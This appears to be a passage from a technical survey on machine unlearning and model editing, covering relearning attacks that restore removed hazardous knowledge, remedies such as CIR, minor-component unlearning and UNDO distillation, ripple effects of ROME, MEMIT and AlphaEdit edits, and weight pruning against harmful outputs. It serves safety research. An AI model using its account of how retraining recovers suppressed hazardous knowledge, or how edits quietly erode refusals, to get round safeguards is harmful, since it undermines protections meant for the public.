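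With typical airplane photographs, the unlearned models behaved much like the retrained one, presumably because any competent classifier recognizes a typical airplane. The test works only for things a model couldn't have inferred. This will be a problem for dual-use knowledge, because a model could work out much of it from the ordinary science its developer wants to keep.

### Recovery from unrelated data and the role of syntax

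Language models can also recover forgotten text after training on data that doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which training on general descriptions of Harry Potter characters led a model to recover an unlearned passage from one of the novels. The usual explanation was that the retraining data shared a topic with the forgotten text. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, ranked retraining data by how closely its subject matched the forgotten material, and closer matches produced more recovery.

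Yoon and colleagues found two flaws in that comparison. The datasets differed in size, so some models received more training than others, and recovery often peaked before BLUR measured it. When they equalized the amount of training and used the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. However, these tests measured word overlap with the original model's answers, which can rise just because a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again.

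Yoon and colleagues' experiment on TOFU avoids this problem by counting only exact names. The model had to forget ten authors and was tested on giving an author's full name from details such as a place and date of birth. The researchers then retrained it on one of two harmless datasets. The first had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second had questions in the same form as the test, with full names as answers, but about different authors.

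The second dataset, which had questions in the same form, restored more names than the first, which had questions about the same authors. This held for all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the second dataset brought names back after a few updates, while the first restored none even after long retraining. This is surprising because the first dataset included the forgotten names themselves, in questions like "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"

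Yoon and colleagues explain the result by splitting each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword, the name itself. During unlearning, the model's loss rose more on the template than on the name. Suppressing the repeated phrasing was an easy way to make the whole answer improbable, so training mostly did that. Retraining on other authors restored the template, and the names returned with it.

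The proposed remedy was to reword the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the change would not be tied to a single template. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, retraining on the same-form data restored no names. Average performance on the retain set also improved, from 0.16 to 0.31, because forgetting took fewer steps. However, the retraining result only shows resistance to the kind of retraining that the rewording was designed to defeat. Showing that the names are gone would require a data-filtered model for comparison and a wider range of retraining data.

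Syntax probably matters less when the forget data is more varied. TOFU's name questions are nearly identical. On a similarity measure based on character edits, they scored 0.45 against the same-form data and 0.23 against the same-topic data. In the Harry Potter part of BLUR, all three kinds of text scored between 0.18 and 0.19. This equal similarity is consistent with the equal recovery there, but can't show that syntax was the cause.

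The finding also doesn't weaken Deeb and Roger's conclusion. Their retraining and test questions had the same format, so restoring the format may well have helped the model to answer. But practicing a format couldn't teach the model when Pac-Man came out, so syntax can explain how retraining reaches a hidden fact only if the fact is still there.

### Unlearning what many facts share

Sondej and Yang propose a broader explanation. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the tendency to follow "is" with an answer. Ordinary unlearning does some of each. By comparing the weight changes for different facts in a small Llama model, they estimated that unlearning the Paris fact also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Retraining on almost any normal text then repairs the shared representations,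 which makes the forgotten fact usable again.

If this is right, collateral damage and easy recovery have the same cause. In support of this, Sondej and Yang ran 50 variants of their method and retrained each model. Retraining did not reverse the unlearning achieved before loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but it usually reversed later unlearning. They chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error because the pattern held up to that point, and all 50 runs used one model and one set of cybersecurity questions. The relationship is suggestive, but the threshold may differ for other models.

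Their remedy, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters each weight change before applying it. For one token, the change to a weight matrix is proportional to $g\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output. CIR finds the directions $p_i$ that are most common across the forget texts and removes them from the activation:

$$a' = a-\sum_i (a\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

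It does the same to the gradient and then uses $g'a'^\top$ as the weight change. This removes most of what the texts have in common and leaves a change specific to each fact. Sondej and Yang combine this with a loss called MLP breaking, which makes each MLP's output on the forget text unlike its original output.

They report that CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy by at least 30 times as much as the best earlier method did, with a thirtieth of the permitted damage to general performance. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier methods barely reduced accuracy at all. A later study provides absolute scores, which are more informative.

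Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A few *dominant components* account for most of the variation on the forget set, and a long tail of *minor components* accounts for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant ones, and retraining often reversed over 90% of those changes. For a component with variance $\sigma_k^2$, their simplified theory predicts that the share reversed after $T$ steps is about

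$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change in one component, it reverses only about 2% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, with and without CIR. They used Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains a model on some facts and tests it on others. The table gives accuracy after retraining and, in brackets, its margin over chance as a share of the original margin.

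| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 54.6% (91%) | 49.8% (64%) |
| MLP breaking | 55.8% (94%) | 58.8% (87%) |
| MLP breaking + minor components | 52.0% (83%) | 57.5% (83%) |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 37.2% (37%) | 29.7% (12%) |
| MLP breaking + CIR + minor components | 31.6% (20%) | 26.4% (4%) |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and targeting minor components does little without it. CIR's effectiveness also depends on the loss it is paired with. When added to RMU, it lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining by only a little, from 54.6% to 50.5%. The best combination barely affected general performance, with MMLU falling from 65.1% to 64.7% in the cybersecurity test. These results are much better than those from 2024.

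The two explanations are also closer than they appear, since CIR removes common directions from the weight change and Xiao and colleagues remove them from the loss. When they removed middle-ranked or random directions from the loss instead, cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. So removing the dominant directions in particular seems to matter.

Neither study compares its models with one trained on filtered data. This hardly matters for the best combination's score in biology, because 26.4% is close to chance. The 31.6% in cybersecurity is harder to interpret, because a model that never learned the facts might also reach it by learning to guess better.

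A more serious uncertainty is that the test can miss facts that remain in the model but are blocked separately. Both methods deliberately avoid shared changes, so low recovery could mean that they removed each fact or that they blocked each one on its own. One way to find out would be to retrain both the unlearned model and a data-filtered model on the forgotten facts and see whether the unlearned model learns them faster.

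Both methods also target narrow facts. Sondej and Yang used 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, and they expect making a model safe in those fields would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. They also doubt that CIR would work unchanged on tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking. CIR treats whatever is common across texts as irrelevant to the target, but the representations behind a tendency may also be common, in which case the filter would protect the tendency from removal.

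### How far the weights move, and which ones

Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned image classifiers resisted relearning better when their weights had moved farther from the original ones. Models also tended to relearn more easily when performance stayed good along the straight line between the two sets of weights, because retraining could then easily move the weights back. Kodama and colleagues' small logic networks fit this account, since gradient ascent had hardly moved their weights.

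Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that push the weights away from their starting point during unlearning. They report that these methods resist relearning better than methods that act on a model's outputs or activations. Their comparison with a retrained model makes this some of the better-controlled evidence for any remedy, but it comes from classifiers much smaller than language models.

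Distance can't be the whole explanation, because adding random noise to every weight also moves a model a long way. Chen and colleagues argue that what matters is *which* weights move. Retraining can change a weight only if the input to that weight is active on the retraining data. A change to weights that are active mainly on forgotten material should therefore survive retraining on other text. They score each unlearned model by

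$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

where $D$ contains the squared change to every weight, $F$ measures each weight's relative importance for the forget set, and $R$ does the same for the retain set. A high score means that unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forget set and spared those that matter for the retain set.

Across 30 unlearned language models, the correlation between this score and recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the distance the weights moved. In Llama-3.2-3B, an older pruning method moved the weights more than 100 times as far as NPO did, but the forgotten answers came back about twice as strongly as they did after NPO. The score distinguishes pruning from ordinary training much better than it ranks methods within either group, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between the two groups.

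With Chen and colleagues' own pruning method, average extraction strength in the 1B version was 0.085 after retraining, close to the reference model's 0.072. By this test, the method had removed nearly all of the target, but it had not preserved general performance, which was about a quarter below the reference model's.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

The remedies so far change the old weights and are meant to leave nothing that retraining can use. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ask in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether this can work if the developer judges success by the model's outputs.

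One experiment used a small language model, with 100 million parameters, trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a data-filtered model trained on the English alone. Two students were then trained to imitate the data-filtered model on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same output probabilities as the data-filtered model, so both would count as nearly perfect unlearning by Ren and colleagues' output-based definition.

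When both students were trained further on Korean, the one that had started from bilingual weights relearned it quickly, whereas the one that had started from random weights took about as long as the data-filtered model. A second experiment, in which the students had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result. This is the clearest demonstration that models that behave identically can retain different amounts of knowledge, because the two students differed only in their starting weights.

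In practice a developer has no data-filtered model, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher instead. It suppressed the unwanted ability but still had it in the weights. They distilled this model into a randomly initialized student. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if those outputs don't reveal the teacher's ability in Korean, the student has little to learn it from. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as well as data-filtered models. Worse teachers produced less robust students. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, and its student was less robust than those of the other teachers.

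Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage using the unlearned model's outputs. More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

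At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of data filtering with 60–80% of the compute, a modest saving for a large model. It saves much more on labeling, since it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training corpus, while data filtering requires classifying all of it. UNDO also adds little compute if a company already plans to distill a large model into a cheaper one, since the company can unlearn before distilling.

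The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP. Relearning became slower in every setting, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and several other methods balanced robustness and general performance about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training corpus contained. That is plausible, but the targets also differ. English and Korean are easy to tell apart in the teacher model's outputs, while the outputs of a good teacher of ordinary biology may contain much of what a student model needs to learn hazardous biology. The WMDP test did not include a data-filtered model, which could have shown how much.

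A member of the team has since concluded more broadly that unlearning that is both easy and robust may be impossible in the networks developers train today. On this view, a network's capabilities share one structure instead of each having a separate part, so how hard it is to remove one depends on how much of that structure has to change. Robust removal would then require serious damage to the network, and the capability might survive even that.

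The CIR results give reason to doubt the strongest form of this argument. CIR took less than three seconds per fact on one graphics processor and did little measurable damage, and retraining recovered little of what it removed in biology. If a comparison with data-filtered models confirms that those facts are gone, removal with little computation is possible for at least some narrow targets. The argument is more convincing for broad capabilities, where the only method discussed here that matched data filtering without a large loss of general performance rebuilt most of the network.

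## Model editing and its ripple effects

Correcting a fact is a more modest goal than removing one, because the old answer can stay in the weights as long as the model gives the new one. The preservation claim still applies in that most other facts should stay the same, but a few should change to match the new one. ROME computes its weight change from an explicit formula, so researchers can calculate how editing one fact disturbs another.

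### How ROME rewrites one fact

An MLP has two main weight matrices. One turns the residual stream into neuron activations, and the other, $W$, turns those activations into the MLP's output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat $W$ as a store of facts. The neuron activations at the last token of a subject's name are a *key* $k$, and the output $Wk$ is a *value*, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works in three steps:

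1. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations at the last token. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. It searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the search keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. It adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that the key $k_*$ now produces $v_*$.

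Many matrices would do for step 3, and ROME picks the one that disturbs other keys least. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of everything else in the store, let $C=KK^\top$, and let $r=v_*-Wk_*$ be the change that the edit needs. If $W$ already fits the stored facts as well as a linear map can, the problem is to

$$\text{minimize } \lVert \Delta K\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta k_*=r$$

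Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Delta C=\lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\lambda$, so $\Delta=\lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. The constraint then fixes $\lambda$:

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Nobody has a list of every key in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. They chose the layer by causal tracing, which later turned out to be a poor guide to where edits work. After the edits, GPT-2 XL answered 99.8% of a standard set of questions with the desired fact, up from 22.2%. The same group's later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and solves for thousands of facts together.

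### How far one edit reaches

Now take another fact with key $k$. The edit changes its value by

$$\Delta k=r\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

In the simplest case, where $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the keys. If the cosine is 0.3, then 30% of the edit carries over, so moving the Space Needle to Paris adds $0.3\,r$ to the layer's output for some other landmark. The model's answer about that landmark may stay the same, because later layers may still favor it, but it could change if another answer was almost as likely. In practice, $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that many keys share, so overlap along those directions carries over less of the edit than the raw cosine suggests.

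Facts about the *same* subject are the hardest case. This kind of transformer processes text from left to right, so "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was built in" produce exactly the same key at "Needle", and the edit applies in full to both prompts. Whether the model can still give the year of construction depends on what $v_*$ happens to contain, and only the extra term in step 2 protects that fact.

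For different subjects, overlap makes disturbance likely but not inevitable. If a developer knows which fact to protect, some matrix can change one key's value and leave the other's alone, provided that the keys don't point the same way. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, work out the cost. If $B$ is the most that $\Delta$ may stretch any unit vector, and the keys have length 1 and cosine $c$, then leaving the other fact untouched requires

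$$\lVert r\rVert\le B\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

At a cosine of 0.3, the largest permissible edit is 95% as large as it would be with no overlap. At 0.9 it is 44% as large, and at 1 no edit is possible. So overlap mostly means that a larger update is needed. The practical difficulty is that a model holds far too many facts for anyone to list the ones to protect.

### Edits that reach too little and too much

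Researchers use "ripple effect" for two opposite failures. In the first, an edit fails to update other facts that follow from it. For example, a model may learn that B is A's new sibling but not that A is B's sibling. The second is collateral damage, where an edit changes unrelated facts. A method can have both problems at once.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for both. It has 2,000 edits that add recent true facts, 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false edits about popular subjects. The questions fall under six criteria, which the paper illustrates with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

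| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson also has the new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
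| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into local edits. They used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA-7B and GPT-NeoX, which range from 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only successful edits and only questions that the model could answer before the edit, so a low score can't be due to a failed edit or missing knowledge.

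The three methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the type of edit. They scored at least 87% on aliases in every setting, but much lower on most other criteria. In GPT-2 XL, logical generalization averaged 27% after ROME and 39% after MEND. Relation specificity was between 34% and 39% for all three methods, so nearly two thirds of unrelated facts about the same subject were wrong after an edit. That is roughly what one would expect if facts about one subject share a key.

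The consequences of an edit were harder to get right when its subject was popular. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". In LLaMA-7B this *in-context editing* beat ROME on consequences and on preservation alike:

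| LLaMA-7B | ROME | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization, random subjects | 54.3% | 71.1% |
| Logical generalization, popular subjects | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Relation specificity, random subjects | 38.9% | 69.6% |
| Relation specificity, popular subjects | 20.6% | 78.0% |

ROME and in-context editing also led to different kinds of errors. Of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME, 34.5% named a wrong object or were unrelated text. After in-context editing, the share was 18%, and the model more often declined to answer. Cohen and colleagues could edit GPT-3 only through the prompt. It averaged 78 to 90% overall but scored only about a third on logical generalization for recent and popular facts, partly because it often declined to answer.

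### Gradient similarity and the wrong consequences

Why do some consequences follow from an edit and others not? Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that it depends on whether the model stores the two facts in similar weights. They measure this with GradSim, the cosine between two gradients:

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

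Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for fact $x$. The reasoning is similar to the argument about keys. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient for fact $x$ changes the probability of fact $y$ by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients, so if the gradients are orthogonal, editing one fact has almost no effect on the other.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and found a correlation of up to 0.85 between GradSim and how well implied facts followed from an edit. The data formed two clusters, apparently of successful and failed edits, so some of that correlation may come from the gap between the clusters rather than a smooth relationship.

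In one of their failure cases, an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, and the models then also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so raising the probability of one raised the other. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for the wrong answer was closer to the edit's gradient. In Baichuan, a Chinese–English model, gradients for the same fact in the two languages were nearly perpendicular, and edits made in one language rarely carried over to the other.

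An edit therefore spreads through shared weights to whatever the model stores nearby, whether or not that follows logically from the edit. But GradSim did not correlate significantly with change on preservation and relation specificity, the two criteria where nothing should change, so in this study it was of little use for predicting collateral damage.

### What happens after thousands of edits

One edit usually does little measurable harm, but developers who want to keep a model up to date would need thousands. Suppose each edit changes a value by the same amount, in unrelated directions, and each edited key has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the key of another fact. Each edit then shifts that fact's value by 2% of the edit's size. Because the directions are unrelated, the shifts partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 2,500 edits the total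 is $0.02\times\sqrt{2500}=1$, so the fact's value has moved as far as a direct edit would have moved it. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a similar dependence on overlap for long series of edits and traces it to superposition.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, measured the damage to facts not linked to any edited fact by a chain of relations. For scattered edits, perplexity on these facts rose by 6 after one ROME edit and by 666 after 50. With MEMIT, it rose by only 2 to 4, even after 200 edits.

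MEMIT fails later. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, then tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one and whether it still answered correctly about similar, unedited subjects.

| After 2,000 edits | Llama 3 8B: new fact | Llama 3 8B: neighbors | GPT-J: new fact | GPT-J: neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
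| Unedited model | 7.9% | 89.5% | 16.2% | 83.1% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% | 98.6% | 63.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% | 99.8% | 75.5% |

A model that ranked the old and new answers at random would score 50% on new facts, so ROME had nearly broken both models, and MEMIT had done the same to Llama 3. Llama 3's scores on six general language tests fell rapidly toward zero after 2,000 edits with the older methods. AlphaEdit, the method Fang and colleagues propose, kept those scores at their original level through 3,000 edits, but Llama 3's score on neighboring facts still fell by about 22 points.

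### AlphaEdit and the limits of the null space

MEMIT *balances* the new facts against the old ones, while AlphaEdit tries to make the old ones untouchable. If $K_0$ holds the keys to preserve and $\Delta K_0=0$, the layer's output for every one of those keys stays exactly as it was. To find such updates, Fang and colleagues take keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Eigenvectors with an eigenvalue near zero are directions that the preserved keys hardly use. With these directions as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them, and AlphaEdit multiplies every update by $P$. Leaving out the terms that limit the update's size and protect earlier edits, the formula for one fact becomes

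$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(Pk_*)^\top}{\lVert Pk_*\rVert^2}$$

A preserved key $k$ with $Pk=0$ feels nothing, however large its cosine with $k_*$.

By the same formula, if $P$ keeps $m$ directions, updates can set new values for at most $m$ independent keys. After that, any further edit must be traded off against earlier ones. The update must also be larger when the edited key lies mostly along preserved directions. If only a tenth of the key's length survives the projection, the update has to be ten times as large, which magnifies any error in $P$.

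Some error is certain, because real eigenvalues are rarely zero and Fang and colleagues treat all those below 0.01 as zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that $P$ is computed from a finite sample of keys, and cites an analysis of how the resulting leak builds up over successive edits.

The choice of sample can matter a great deal. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit with keys from Wikipedia text reduced Qwen3's scores on grade-school mathematics and programming to almost zero. Both scores stayed near their original level with keys gathered by the paper's own method. OLMo2 and Llama 3 were stable with either sample. For Qwen3, the Wikipedia keys evidently missed directions that mathematics and code depend on, so the projection did not protect them.

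Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main scores at 2,000 edits and then kept going:

| Edits with AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B: new facts | Llama 3 8B: neighbors | GPT-J: new facts | GPT-J: neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits. I doubt that explanation because GPT-J later recovers, and a full null space wouldn't empty itself. If the last row of the GPT-J column averages over all 10,000 edits, at least 95% of the first 5,000 must have been in place at the end, even though the model appeared to have lost them at the halfway point. Suresh and Hariharan also leave open whether the recovery is an artifact.

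The general tests of Llama 3 8B are better evidence of a limit. Over 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits it also did much worse on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. None of the edits concerned safety, so a developer who only updated facts could weaken a model's refusals without noticing. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, the dominant directions of the edited weight matrix rotated until their similarity to the originals was below 0.3, as general ability collapsed.

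How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B rated 99.8% of the new facts more likely than the old ones, and its score on neighboring facts fell by only four points, but Phi-3 and Gemma 2 scored below 50% on the new facts. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that a normalization step after the MLP in Gemma 2 rescales the edit, which breaks the linear arithmetic. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their probability-based scores were excellent, and couldn't determine whether the edits or the public code caused the problem.

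### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

Since nobody can protect every fact, it would help to know in advance which ones are at risk. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a simple predictor. For each fact, their method CLaRE records the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the subject, in the last of the layers that causal tracing marks as important for facts. The predicted entanglement of facts $i$ and $j$ is

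$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j)=\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

This is close to the overlap of keys, because each layer computes its keys from hidden states like these.

Baser and colleagues compared CLaRE's predictions with the actual changes in 1,000 pairs, each consisting of an edited fact and a bystander fact, using five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. In Llama 3, CLaRE needs about 16 kilobytes per fact, while a full gradient needs 32 gigabytes.

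The correlations are probably lower for typical pairs, though CLaRE would still outperform GradSim. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that cover a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise a correlation. In their layer-by-layer analysis, they found correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison.

Because the records are small, Baser and colleagues could map 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a score above 0.7 with 1,257 others. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A developer who protected only facts about Winslet would miss most of the facts at risk. But the score predicts only that a fact will move, not whether it should, and the researchers haven't yet built it into an editing method.

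### Editing a fact together with its neighborhood

Huang and colleagues combine both concerns. They first tested five existing editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit made more of the required changes than ROME did (66.8% against 60.5%) but also damaged more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2% against 65.9%). Protecting a broad sample of Wikipedia facts, as AlphaEdit does, evidently doesn't protect the facts closest to the edit.

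Damage to facts that should be preserved rose steadily as their keys got closer to the edited key. Edits most often had the proper consequences when the keys were moderately close. When related facts had nearly identical keys but needed different new answers, the edits interfered with each other.

Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), therefore plans the values for a whole neighborhood before changing any weights. For the edited fact and the related facts that should change with it, it chooses values $v_i$ that minimize

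$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum pushes each value toward producing its new answer $o_i^*$. The second keeps changes small, especially where $d_i$, the largest cosine with any key to be preserved, is high. The third penalizes very different values for facts whose keys are close together, since $s_{ij}$ grows as the keys get closer. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, JNO doesn't make the edit. Otherwise it applies them using AlphaEdit's projection.

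On 839 popular-subject edits from RippleEdits, JNO gave Llama 3 higher scores than AlphaEdit for logical generalization (72.1% vs. 60.5%) and relation specificity (72.4% vs. 55.7%), but fewer of the requested edits succeeded (96.2% vs. 99.2%). JNO refused only 3.7% of requests, yet without the refusals its generalization and specificity scores both dropped to about 66%. This may be because the edits accumulated in one model, so a few bad ones could damage many others.

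Removing the middle term of the objective mainly hurt preservation (relation specificity fell by 16 points), while removing the last term mainly hurt consequences (logical generalization fell by 11). Consequences and preservation can therefore be controlled partly separately, and a better method can improve both. However, Huang and colleagues gave JNO and the competing methods a list of related facts to edit along with each request. The scores therefore measure how well a method can write a set of consistent facts into a model, not whether the model infers the consequences itself.

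### When an isolated edit is the wrong goal

Cohen and colleagues give the example of editing a model to place Rome in France instead of Italy. A perfectly isolated edit would change only that answer, so the model would still place the Colosseum, which is in Rome, in Italy. This edit would score perfectly on a test that rewards unchanged answers. The preservation claim makes sense for editing only if it exempts everything that follows from the new fact.

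It is often unclear what follows from an edit. "Rome is in France", "the Colosseum is in Rome" and "the Colosseum is in Italy" can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine whether to move the Colosseum to France or out of Rome. RippleEdits uses handwritten rules for 54 relations to decide such cases, and follows consequences for at most two steps. The rules are sensible for siblings and mothers. But the consequences of a counterfactual edit, such as moving Rome to France, can't be checked against the real world, so part of a method's score depends on whether it matches the rule-writers' choices. Edits that reflect real changes could, at least in principle, be compared with a model trained on text written after the change, which would be a better standard.

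An edit can also produce its consequences in two ways. It can spread through shared weights, which carry it to similar facts, implied facts and even negations. Or the model can reason from the new fact when someone asks a question, which is how in-context editing works. *RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) strengthened this reasoning by adding worked examples that break a question into steps. On questions that chain two to four facts, Vicuna-7B answered 12.2% correctly after ROME, 20.6% with the new fact in the prompt, and 87.3% with the worked examples as well. The last figure is generous, because the examples came from the same benchmark as the questions and a correct answer to any of three phrasings counted. The approach also needs a model that can reason. On RippleEdits, the older GPT-J did slightly better with MEMIT (50.2%) than with worked examples (47.5%).

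The prompt may therefore be the best place to correct a fact. A prompt doesn't remove the old fact, which stays in the weights and returns whenever someone leaves out the correction. Removal is also harder because other facts can imply the one being removed. A model that has lost the fact that Rome is in Italy can infer it from knowing that the Colosseum is in both Rome and Italy, so a developer would have to delete such facts too, even though they are true and harmless.

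## Pruning weights to remove a behavior

Pruning has produced some of the strongest evidence for the separability assumption. In several models, zeroing at most about one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers with little loss of other abilities. But the pruned models kept most of the knowledge behind those answers, and the same method failed when applied to factual knowledge.

### Scoring and choosing weights

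Deleting every weight in turn to see what happens would take billions of runs, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. Let $x$ be a prompt with a response, and let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the model's loss on the response, which is higher when the response is less likely. The score of a weight $w$ is

$$I(w,x)=w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial w}$$

Zeroing the weight changes it by $-w$, so to first order the loss changes by $-I(w,x)$. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient on a harmful response is −0.02. Its score is −0.01, so zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.01, which makes the response about 1% less likely. Zeroing a weight with a score of +0.01 would make the response more likely.

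The estimate assumes that each weight's effect is linear and independent of the other weights. Neither assumption holds exactly when researchers remove thousands of weights at once, so they still have to test the pruned model.

Many high-scoring weights also do ordinary work. Writing malware takes grammar and programming, so weights that support either will score highly on malware too. Researchers therefore score the weights again on harmless prompts and exclude those that matter there. If $S_{\text{target}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights for the target behavior and $S_{\text{benign}}(p)$ is the top fraction $p$ for harmless tasks, they prune

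$$S(p,q)=S_{\text{target}}(q)\setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p)$$

Raising $p$ protects more ordinary ability but leaves fewer weights to prune. If a behavior depended only on weights that ordinary tasks also need, this method would leave nothing useful to prune.

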